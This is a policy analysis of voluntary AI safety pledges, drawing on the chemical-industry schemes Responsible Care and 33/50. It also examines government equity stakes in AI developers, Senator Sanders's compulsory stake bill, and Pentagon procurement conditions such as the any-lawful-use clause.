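The participation condition also helps explain why it is hard to tell whether voluntary schemes work. Joining costs least for a firm that already planned to do what the scheme asks. If a developer has already budgeted for 95 of the 100 that the tests cost, its true c is 5, and it will join for the publicity even without a threat. Its record will later look better than those of firms outside the scheme, though the scheme has changed almost nothing. This is selection bias, and a simple comparison of members with non-members cannot remove it.

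Chemical plants have provided some of the best data on why companies join or refuse voluntary schemes. Since 1987, American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA whether or not they belong to one, so researchers can track both members and non-members.

The chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, began in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company chose its own target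 and graded its own progress.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the scheme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. So voluntary schemes do not always attract the best performers. A firm with a poor record may have the most to gain from appearing as responsible as its peers, and King and Lenox described membership as a possible "smoke screen".

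Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of their type. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They warned against asserting too strongly that the scheme had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. There is stronger evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

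Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case it changed those companies more than its own members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to be in the scheme but had no other link to its pollution, such as whether it already belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across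 the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate is reliable only if long-standing members of the association did not differ from other firms in other ways that affect pollution.

The EPA's 33/50 programme was closer to an AI pledge, because a government asked for it. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives, eventually about 8,100 of them, to ask for help cutting emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 from 1988 levels. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. They received publicity and certificates, and did not have to accept individual numerical targets. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or for dropping out later, and the EPA promised "no special scrutiny" of those that stayed out. But Innes and Sam found that members later had an easier time with regulators,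 so some may have joined because they did not fully trust that promise.

Emissions reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the programme began in 1991, so it cannot have caused the cuts companies made between 1988 and then. Later studies disagree about how much it reduced emissions afterwards. In a review of voluntary programmes, EPA economists called the evidence mixed (EPA 2016). One early study found that participants reduced their emissions by more than non-participants did, but later work found little effect. The economists also noted that the threat of a law applies to every polluter, so it may lead non-participants to cut emissions too. That would narrow the difference between the groups even if the threat is working.

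Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined 33/50, comparing plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA with plants that had not. The commitment did not make plants more likely to cut their emissions. This method removes many differences between companies, but it would miss any effect of a head office ordering cuts at all its plants. Another study of individual plants did find a reduction. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted that researchers on each side of the dispute argued "with equal conviction".

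American nuclear power companies seem to have done better. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice took its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The scholar Joseph Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition, so other industries may not find its success easy to repeat. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care adopted outside certification in the 2000s.

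### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign. The signatories' eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what their models can do.

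Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For instance, the companies had promised to "advance privacy" without saying what would count.

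The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it signed a year after the first group, only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. The highest average, 92% for watermarking and similar labels, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got full marks.

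The study's main weakness is that a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

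The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which is selection bias again. Every company scored a point for reporting what its models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. Promises like that are a better test of whether a pledge changes behaviour, because keeping them is a burden and brings in few customers.

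The July 2023 text was easy to sign because it covered only models more powerful than any already released, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never built a model beyond that level could join without taking on any duties for its products. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked about this, the British government replied that the newest agreements "speak for themselves".

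Sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025. The first group included Zhipu, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, whereas American companies dominated the White House list. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would measure and manage severe risks. The UK government announced that they had also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

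Seven outside experts used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, also recorded which of the nine had signed in Seoul and which had published a framework.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Published a safety framework | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 |
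|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 83% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 77% (Google) | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Did not sign | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Did not sign | F |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table had published a framework, which is the easiest of their promises to check. Z.ai and Mistral still had not done so two years after the summit. Neither of the two companies that declined to sign had published one, which is consistent with the pledge having some effect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks or drafts before they signed, so joining required little new work from them.

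Whether a company had signed was a poor guide to its overall grade. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice and came last. Meta refused to sign the code and came fourth. Alibaba signed neither and finished above xAI and Mistral. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the grades cover many things that the Seoul commitments do not.

The grades also have weaknesses. The experts relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose, which they could not check, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, since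 their customers can build in whatever controls they need. This complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework it had agreed to release.

Developers' retreat from earlier promises may matter more than any grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A developer that pauses alone faces a harsher form of the free-rider problem, because it loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, and the dangerous model may arrive anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option of a pause, but only if several well-funded companies in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time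 on terms that others could verify. Under that condition, a refusal by one of those companies would free the others from pausing.

### Speed, habit and the falling threat

Voluntary schemes can start quickly because an agency does not have to wait for the legislature. The White House had promises from seven companies in July 2023, while the EU's binding duties for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods, which was useful in 2023, when nobody knew what a good test for a dangerous model looked like and a detailed law might have locked in a bad one. A pledge can also cover companies in different countries more easily than a statute can, as the Chinese and Emirati signatures in Seoul suggest.

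Some pledges later become law. Safety frameworks began as a few companies' own policies, then became part of the Seoul commitments and later of legislation, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one. By then, lawmakers could point to companies that already published frameworks, and those companies had less reason to object. They may even have welcomed a rule that imposed the same requirements on their rivals. The Future of Life Institute observed that the leading American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The timing fits the participation condition, since p was approaching 1, but it also makes it hard to know how much the pledge would have achieved without the deadlines.

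However, companies can keep a vague promise by doing very little, and they can leave when it becomes expensive. A pledge's success can even encourage them to do so. Suppose a developer joins when it puts the chance of a law at 0.5. The pledge reassures legislators, who move on to other things, and the chance falls to 0.1. Staying in the scheme still costs 100, but it is now worth only 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40. The developer would save money by leaving, or by keeping its name on the list and letting the work lapse. Without outside checks, staying on the list in name only would save it more than leaving, because it would keep the publicity.

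The drafting problems are the easier ones to fix. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state what evidence would count as keeping each promise, fit promises to the kind of company making them, and have companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. They found that a second set of White House commitments, made in 2024 on sexual images created or shared without consent, already included some of these ideas. Reports would expose a company that had stopped doing the work, but they would not make the work cheaper. If a promise costs more than the publicity is worth, legislators would also have to keep the threat of legislation credible after the signing, for example by continuing work on a bill that would take effect if too few companies kept their promises.

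## Government equity stakes in AI developers

A government that owns shares in an AI developer keeps its influence until it sells them, whereas the threat of legislation fades when legislators turn to other business. Under the voluntary proposals for public ownership, though, each developer would first have to agree to give up the shares.

### From a wealth fund to a 5% offer

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April and that Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials. On 2 June, Senator Sanders announced his bill for a compulsory stake. On the morning of 5 June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Hours later, Trump told reporters that the government might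 take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing".

Altman and Sanders met that month but did not agree. Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as an attempt to buy off the public, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, so 5% of its profits would have been worth much less than 5% of the company, at least at first.

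Altman had discussed the 5% plan with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by the time the Financial Times reported it on 2 July. The report came a week after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, as CTV News noted. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were "very preliminary", and the administration had not taken up the offer.

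Tech Times had already reported that Anthropic was not taking part. The company had suggested another way to share the proceeds of AI, a "digital dividend" paid out of taxes on the AI sector, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A developer can reasonably turn down a donation scheme but support a tax, since its rivals would have to pay the tax too.

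Google and Meta gave no sign that they would take part. The request is a poor fit for them because a 5% stake in Google's parent company, for example, would include a share of its search engine and YouTube. Their directors would have to explain to shareholders why they should give away part of a business that earns most of its money from advertising to settle a question about AI.

A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, it would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year would distribute about $3.1 billion annually, or about $9 per person. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which OpenAI took as its model, paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. The fund would need a source of cash, and a company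 losing billions of dollars a year is unlikely to pay dividends.

Alaska also owned land that oil companies wanted to drill on, so they had to pay the state. Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the Alaskan and Norwegian funds drew on resources their governments already owned or controlled. A developer that declined OpenAI's plan, however, would not lose access to anything the government owns.

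### What 5% of the votes can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. As in other Delaware companies, the board runs the business. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large decisions, such as mergers, and each share normally carries one vote. A 5% shareholder cannot order the company to delay a model, show its test results to officials or accept a military contract.

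A government with a 5% stake could not normally choose a director. Under the usual rules, shareholders with a majority of the votes can fill every seat. Some companies let shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, but even then a 5% holder could be sure of a seat only on a board of at least 20. The government would face a further obstacle at OpenAI, whose nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors when it reorganised in October 2025.

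A merger generally needs the support of a majority of all voting shares. The government's 5% would decide the vote only if the other shareholders were almost evenly divided, for example with 47% of all shares in favour and 48% against.

A shareholder with a proper purpose can also inspect some company records, although Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. A shareholder who owns at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh the interests they are supposed to consider. A 5% stake would therefore let the government sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting the public. The government would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in the result, unless no sensible person could approve of the decision.

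The government could bargain for more control without asking for more shares. A board seat would give it one vote among perhaps nine and let it see decisions before the company made them. But a director owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, so the government's nominee could not simply follow instructions from the White House. Officials who mainly want safety results might find a contractual right to information more useful, since it could require the company to hand over every evaluation of a new model within a week.

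A golden share is a special share whose holder can veto certain decisions. A company's charter could require the holder's consent before the company moves abroad or releases a model above some level of capability. The share could be worth a dollar and still give the government more power over a release than $62.5 billion of ordinary stock. It would be less useful for making a company do something, such as build a model for the Pentagon, because a veto can only stop a decision.

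### Intel and US Steel

The government's 9.9% stake in Intel is about twice the proportion OpenAI suggested, but gives it very little control. Intel (2025) described the investment as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and recommended proposals, and against anything the board does not recommend. It can vote freely in a few cases, such as when a proposal would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

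The government's agreement with Intel gives the company's board a large shareholder that will usually vote with it. Intel warned other shareholders in a filing that their votes would count for less. A similar agreement with OpenAI could strengthen its executives, even though the public stake was supposed to make them more accountable.

The Intel agreement does contain one term meant to influence a business decision. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy roughly another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel could still sell the foundry, but issuing shares at that discount would reduce the value of its other shareholders' stakes. The deterrent has grown with Intel's share price, which Axios reported in July 2026 had risen nearly 400% since the deal.

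Intel was to receive about $8.9 billion in return for the shares. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that the Commerce Department agreed to pay early, and the rest was for a programme to make secure chips for the government. The department also released Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, thought this ran against the spirit of a law meant to get chip factories built. The government had more say over Intel's factories through conditional grants than it gained as a shareholder.

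The government got a golden share in US Steel instead of making a large investment. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, wanted to buy US Steel, and the President could block the purchase on national security grounds. The administration made the share a condition of its approval. The share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investments and relocating jobs. It also lets the President appoint an independent director. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois after the administration signalled that it would use its powers under the share.

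| | Intel | US Steel | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 9.9% | One special share | 5% | 50% |
| Votes | With the board, apart from a few exceptions | Veto over listed decisions | Not announced | Full voting rights |
| Board seat | None | One independent director | Not announced | Yes |
| What the company gets | Grant money sooner, with fewer duties | Approval of its sale | Nothing officially | Nothing |
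| How a company could refuse | Keep the old grant and its conditions | Abandon the sale | Say no | It could not |

The government's control in these cases depended more on what the company needed from it than on how many shares it received. US Steel and its buyer needed the President's approval to complete their deal. A developer that needs no comparable approval has little reason to issue a golden share, though one waiting for permission to release a model might agree to it.

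### Legal authority for a stake

The CHIPS Act authorises the Commerce Department to give chipmakers "financial assistance", and the department has broad power to choose the form of its agreements. The act neither mentions equity as a form of support nor forbids it. In 2022 Senators Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring recipients to give the government equity or the right to buy it, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment. Harrell said that reading the act to allow the Intel stake would be expansive but not implausible.

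That reading does little to help the government get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no chip-factory grants to exchange for them. If the companies donated shares, the government would not need money to buy them, but it would still need legal authority to hold them and distribute the proceeds. An existing statute lets the Treasury accept gifts of shares if it sells them to reduce the public debt, so it could not keep those shares in a fund. The Constitution also forbids the government to pay money out of the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, so officials could not send every American a dividend on their own authority. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in February 2025, but DeHaven objected that an executive order cannot create one.

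Government lawyers might try other statutes. The Defense Production Act lets the President support the production of critical technologies "without regard to" many other legal limits, and Harrell thought the Defense Department had relied on it for its stake in the mining company MP Materials. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Congress considered amending that act to authorise equity stakes expressly. The Development Finance Corporation, a separate agency, can already buy minority stakes, but it exists to promote economic development abroad. Stretching the act or the corporation's powers to cover a permanent fund for American households would invite the argument that the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for a step of such economic importance.

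A company that willingly gives the government shares is unlikely to sue to get them back. Harrell suggested that a company denied a grant or licence for refusing to hand over equity might sue. A developer that declines could therefore be best placed to test whether the programme is legal.

### Whether a stake would reach a developer that declines

Even if the government owned all of OpenAI, it would have no right as a shareholder to vote at Anthropic or see its safety tests. Any influence over a developer that declined would have to be indirect, through better treatment of the companies in the scheme or worse treatment of the one outside it.

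*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) warned that a purchasing office might favour a company in which the government had an interest. The financial incentive to buy a worse model from that company would be small. If OpenAI made a 20% profit on a $200 million contract, the public's 5% share would be $2 million. Officials might still favour OpenAI because they had announced the partnership and wanted it to look successful.

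A developer would also compare the favours with the value of the equity it gave up. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced trillion-dollar share offerings. Five per cent of a trillion dollars is $50 billion, or 250 times the maximum value of the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025. Under the participation condition, access to contracts the size of the Pentagon agreement would be far less than enough to justify giving up the stake. Quicker permission to release models might be enough, if the government controls releases and uses that control to reward its partners. Officials restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions at the end of that month.

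A developer that declines a government stake could also win customers by advertising its independence. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected a government stake to make business buyers in Europe and Asia question the neutrality of American AI companies. Other governments might demand shares as a condition of market access. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws.

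The conflict of interest is more serious in regulation than in purchasing. If a delayed release took 10% off OpenAI's November valuation, the public's stake would lose $6.25 billion. If every developer had given the public the same percentage stake, officials would have a financial reason to be lenient with all of them. If one had declined, a strict decision against it would cost the fund nothing and could even make it money, because some of its customers would move to rivals the public partly owned.

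This makes biased regulation more likely, but officials might not act on the incentive. They do not receive the fund's profits, and a disaster caused by a badly tested model could hurt them more politically than a fall in share prices. Congress could also put the shares under separate managers and forbid those managers to discuss model releases with regulators. This separation might not last, however. *The Shareholder President* says that at Intel the government is regulator, investor and political actor at once, and it calls the Supreme Court precedent that lets Congress shield some agencies from the President "all but dead".

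The developer that declined would have some legal protection. It could challenge a decision that punished it for its views, as Anthropic did successfully in August 2026, and a losing bidder can protest the award of a federal contract. Lawfare observed that most government stakes are hard for anyone to challenge in court, but that the Defense Department's stakes in its own suppliers create a "glaring conflict of interest". Legal challenges work best against decisions that leave a record, and a regulator that favors one company by answering its calls faster may not leave one.

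### The dispute over voluntary stakes

The government's stake in Intel is the best financial evidence for supporters of equity stakes. The shares are worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, and the government obtained them without needing Congress to approve new money. But chip stocks generally rose over the same period. Intel was also the most prominent of about 30 federal equity deals, so its success is weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

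Another argument for equity stakes is fairness. When the government takes a risk on a company, taxpayers who would have paid for a failure can reasonably ask for part of the gain. That argument doesn't fit OpenAI's proposal well, because the public would put up no money. The proposal's supporters make the broader claim that people who may lose work to AI should own some of what replaces them.

It is less clear what OpenAI would get in return. Bandyopadhyay thought that a stake taken before the company's share offering could ease investors' worries about regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors who support a compulsory stake, called the same exchange bribery to stall regulation. They expected a voluntary deal to produce non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, which a later administration could cancel. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked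 more like a "political move" than a plan to share the benefits of AI.

Huddleston and DeHaven come from the other side of politics but reach a similar conclusion about consent. They argue that a deal cannot be on ordinary market terms when one party decides the other's contracts, antitrust cases and permits. Both they and Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust a private bargain between a president and a chief executive, but Huddleston and DeHaven want the government to stay out of ownership altogether, while Bearer-Friend and Polcz want it to own ten times as much under a public law.

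Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* offers a more practical way to judge such deals. It asks whether the government has defensible legal authority, whether it has a clear purpose, whether another tool would serve that purpose better, and whether it has planned how to sell its stake. OpenAI's proposal has a fairly clear purpose, to share the gains from AI, but does poorly on the other questions. Congress would probably have to supply the authority, a tax could raise money from every developer, and a fund meant to pay dividends indefinitely has no plan to sell. The case for shares over a tax is strongest if developers become enormously valuable long before they make taxable profits.

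### Senator Sanders's compulsory version

Sanders published the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explained that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, so a shareholder who owned 10% before the tax would own 5% afterwards.

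The bill would override company rules that normally let boards or shareholders decide whether to issue stock. A company that failed to hand over the shares would owe a $1 million penalty in addition to the shares. Other provisions aim to stop companies from moving their legal home abroad to avoid the tax. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, which would be a large task for Google or Microsoft. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) pointed out that the bill's definition extends well beyond model developers to companies such as Amazon and Nvidia.

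A seven-member commission, nominated by the President from a list provided by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block any merger and would need only a small shareholder's support to win most other votes. The commission would also place representatives on each company's board, who would have to pursue aims such as worker welfare and public safety even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests. The bill would protect these representatives from lawsuits by other shareholders, removing the duty that would restrain a government nominee under ordinary Delaware law.

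The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That payment is 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided by the population. Sanders said that the money would come from company dividends and that the fund could not sell its shares. Private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. But Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable.

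Bearer-Friend and Polcz assumed that the fund could raise cash by regularly selling shares, but this doesn't match Sanders's account of his bill. The American Action Forum objected that representatives with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies and could end up coordinating the companies' behaviour, even though the bill forbids it. A safety advocate might welcome some coordination, such as an agreement to delay dangerous models, but the same arrangement could keep prices high.

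Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. If it did pass, companies would almost certainly challenge it under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Ilya Somin argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it. Somin compared it to taking half of someone's house, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by making a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for cable equipment.

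Supporters answer that every tax takes property without compensation, and that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argued that the same principle covers taxes paid in corporate shares. Supporters can also argue that the bill takes no one's existing shares, since the company issues new ones.

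The shells are a useful precedent for payment in kind, but they gave Maryland no control over the oyster companies. Sanders wants voting shares so that the public could block corporate decisions, and Somin relied on that purpose to distinguish the plan from a tax. Non-voting shares would be easier to defend as a tax, but they would give up much of what Sanders wants. Paying compensation would also answer the objection, but the $7 trillion required is roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

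The tax could also fail under the Constitution's apportionment rule, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. California has less than an eighth of the US population, so its taxpayers could bear no more than that share of the total, however many AI companies were based there. Glogower (2024) described apportionment as impracticable or impossible for a modern tax and criticised the Supreme Court for giving the rule so much importance. To avoid the rule, the bill calls the levy an excise, which is a tax on an activity, here running a large AI business. In 1911 the Court upheld a federal excise on doing business as a corporation, even though Congress had measured it by the company's income.

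Taking half of a company's equity is much closer to a wealth tax than taking a percentage of its income. *Moore v. United States*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about foreign corporate earnings, left the limits on such taxes uncertain. In an abstract published in TaxProf Blog's *Gamage & Brooks* (2026), David Gamage and John Brooks found two potentially competing ideas in the recent cases. One would restrict what Congress can tax as income, while the other would let it use excises to tax things close to wealth. The Sanders bill depends on the second idea, which the Court has not tested on anything like a 50% levy paid in voting stock.

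Somin also suggested that a government could get the shares without such a tax by offering subsidies or applying regulatory pressure until companies agreed to hand them over. He thought this approach was open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. The companies' consent would be nominal, though a company willing to bear the pressure could still refuse.

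## Conditions attached to government purchasing

A government can influence an AI developer without owning any of it by setting purchasing conditions that the developer must accept to make a sale. Officials can write these conditions without a new statute, but a developer that would rather lose the sale can refuse them.

### From memo to subcontract

A purchasing condition usually begins as an instruction from a senior official to other officials. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The memorandum bound only Hegseth's subordinates. The department generally needs a company's consent to add a clause to an existing agreement, so it had to negotiate with the four developers it had signed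 up in July 2025.

President Trump ordered in July 2025 that language models bought for federal use be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and purchasing, told agencies how to comply. The Pentagon's contracting office sent out its templates on 20 October 2026, about fifteen months after the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three of them: a form on which the buying office chooses what information to demand, wording on which documents bidders must submit, and wording for the contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the purchase.

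The last step is the flow-down, in which the prime contractor copies the clause into its subcontracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the firm would have been responsible for the compliance of the developer whose model it used. But it gets that model through a standard online agreement it has no power to negotiate. If the developer won't accept the government's terms, the firm has to find another model or give up the sale. A developer can therefore lose business through a flow-down even if it has never dealt with the government.

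### The freedom to choose suppliers

The leading case on the government's freedom as a buyer is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), a dispute over minimum wages at government suppliers. Lukens and other steelmakers argued that Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had drawn the districts used to set those wages too broadly. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because nobody has a legal right to sell to the government and Congress had written the wage rules as instructions to the government's own buyers. It did not decide whether the districts were too broad.

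A developer that objects to an AI clause starts from the same weak position, although suppliers have since gained more legal recourse. In 1952 Congress let companies challenge this kind of wage decision in court, and losing bidders can now protest contract awards.

Courts have also stopped presidents from using contracts to override other laws. In 1995 President Clinton issued an order meant to keep large federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers. A federal appeals court struck it down the next year because federal labour law allowed employers to hire replacements. The judges also thought that a rule affecting millions of workers looked more like regulation than purchasing. Several appeals courts likewise left in place rulings that blocked President Biden's 2021 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees.

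A clause about how the government may use a product it has bought is much easier to defend, because it concerns the purchase itself and no statute gives a software company a right to restrict military use. The legal risk grows as a condition extends beyond the product to how the supplier runs the rest of its business.

### The any-lawful-use clause

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". For example, if a developer's policy forbids using its model to select targets, the clause still lets the military use it that way when the law allows commanders to select targets with software.

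OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for its classified work but kept its cloud-based safeguards. xAI reportedly accepted the standard in February 2026, and no comparable safeguards have been made public. Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Under the terms, Google's system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations. In May the department announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions and did not accept the clause.

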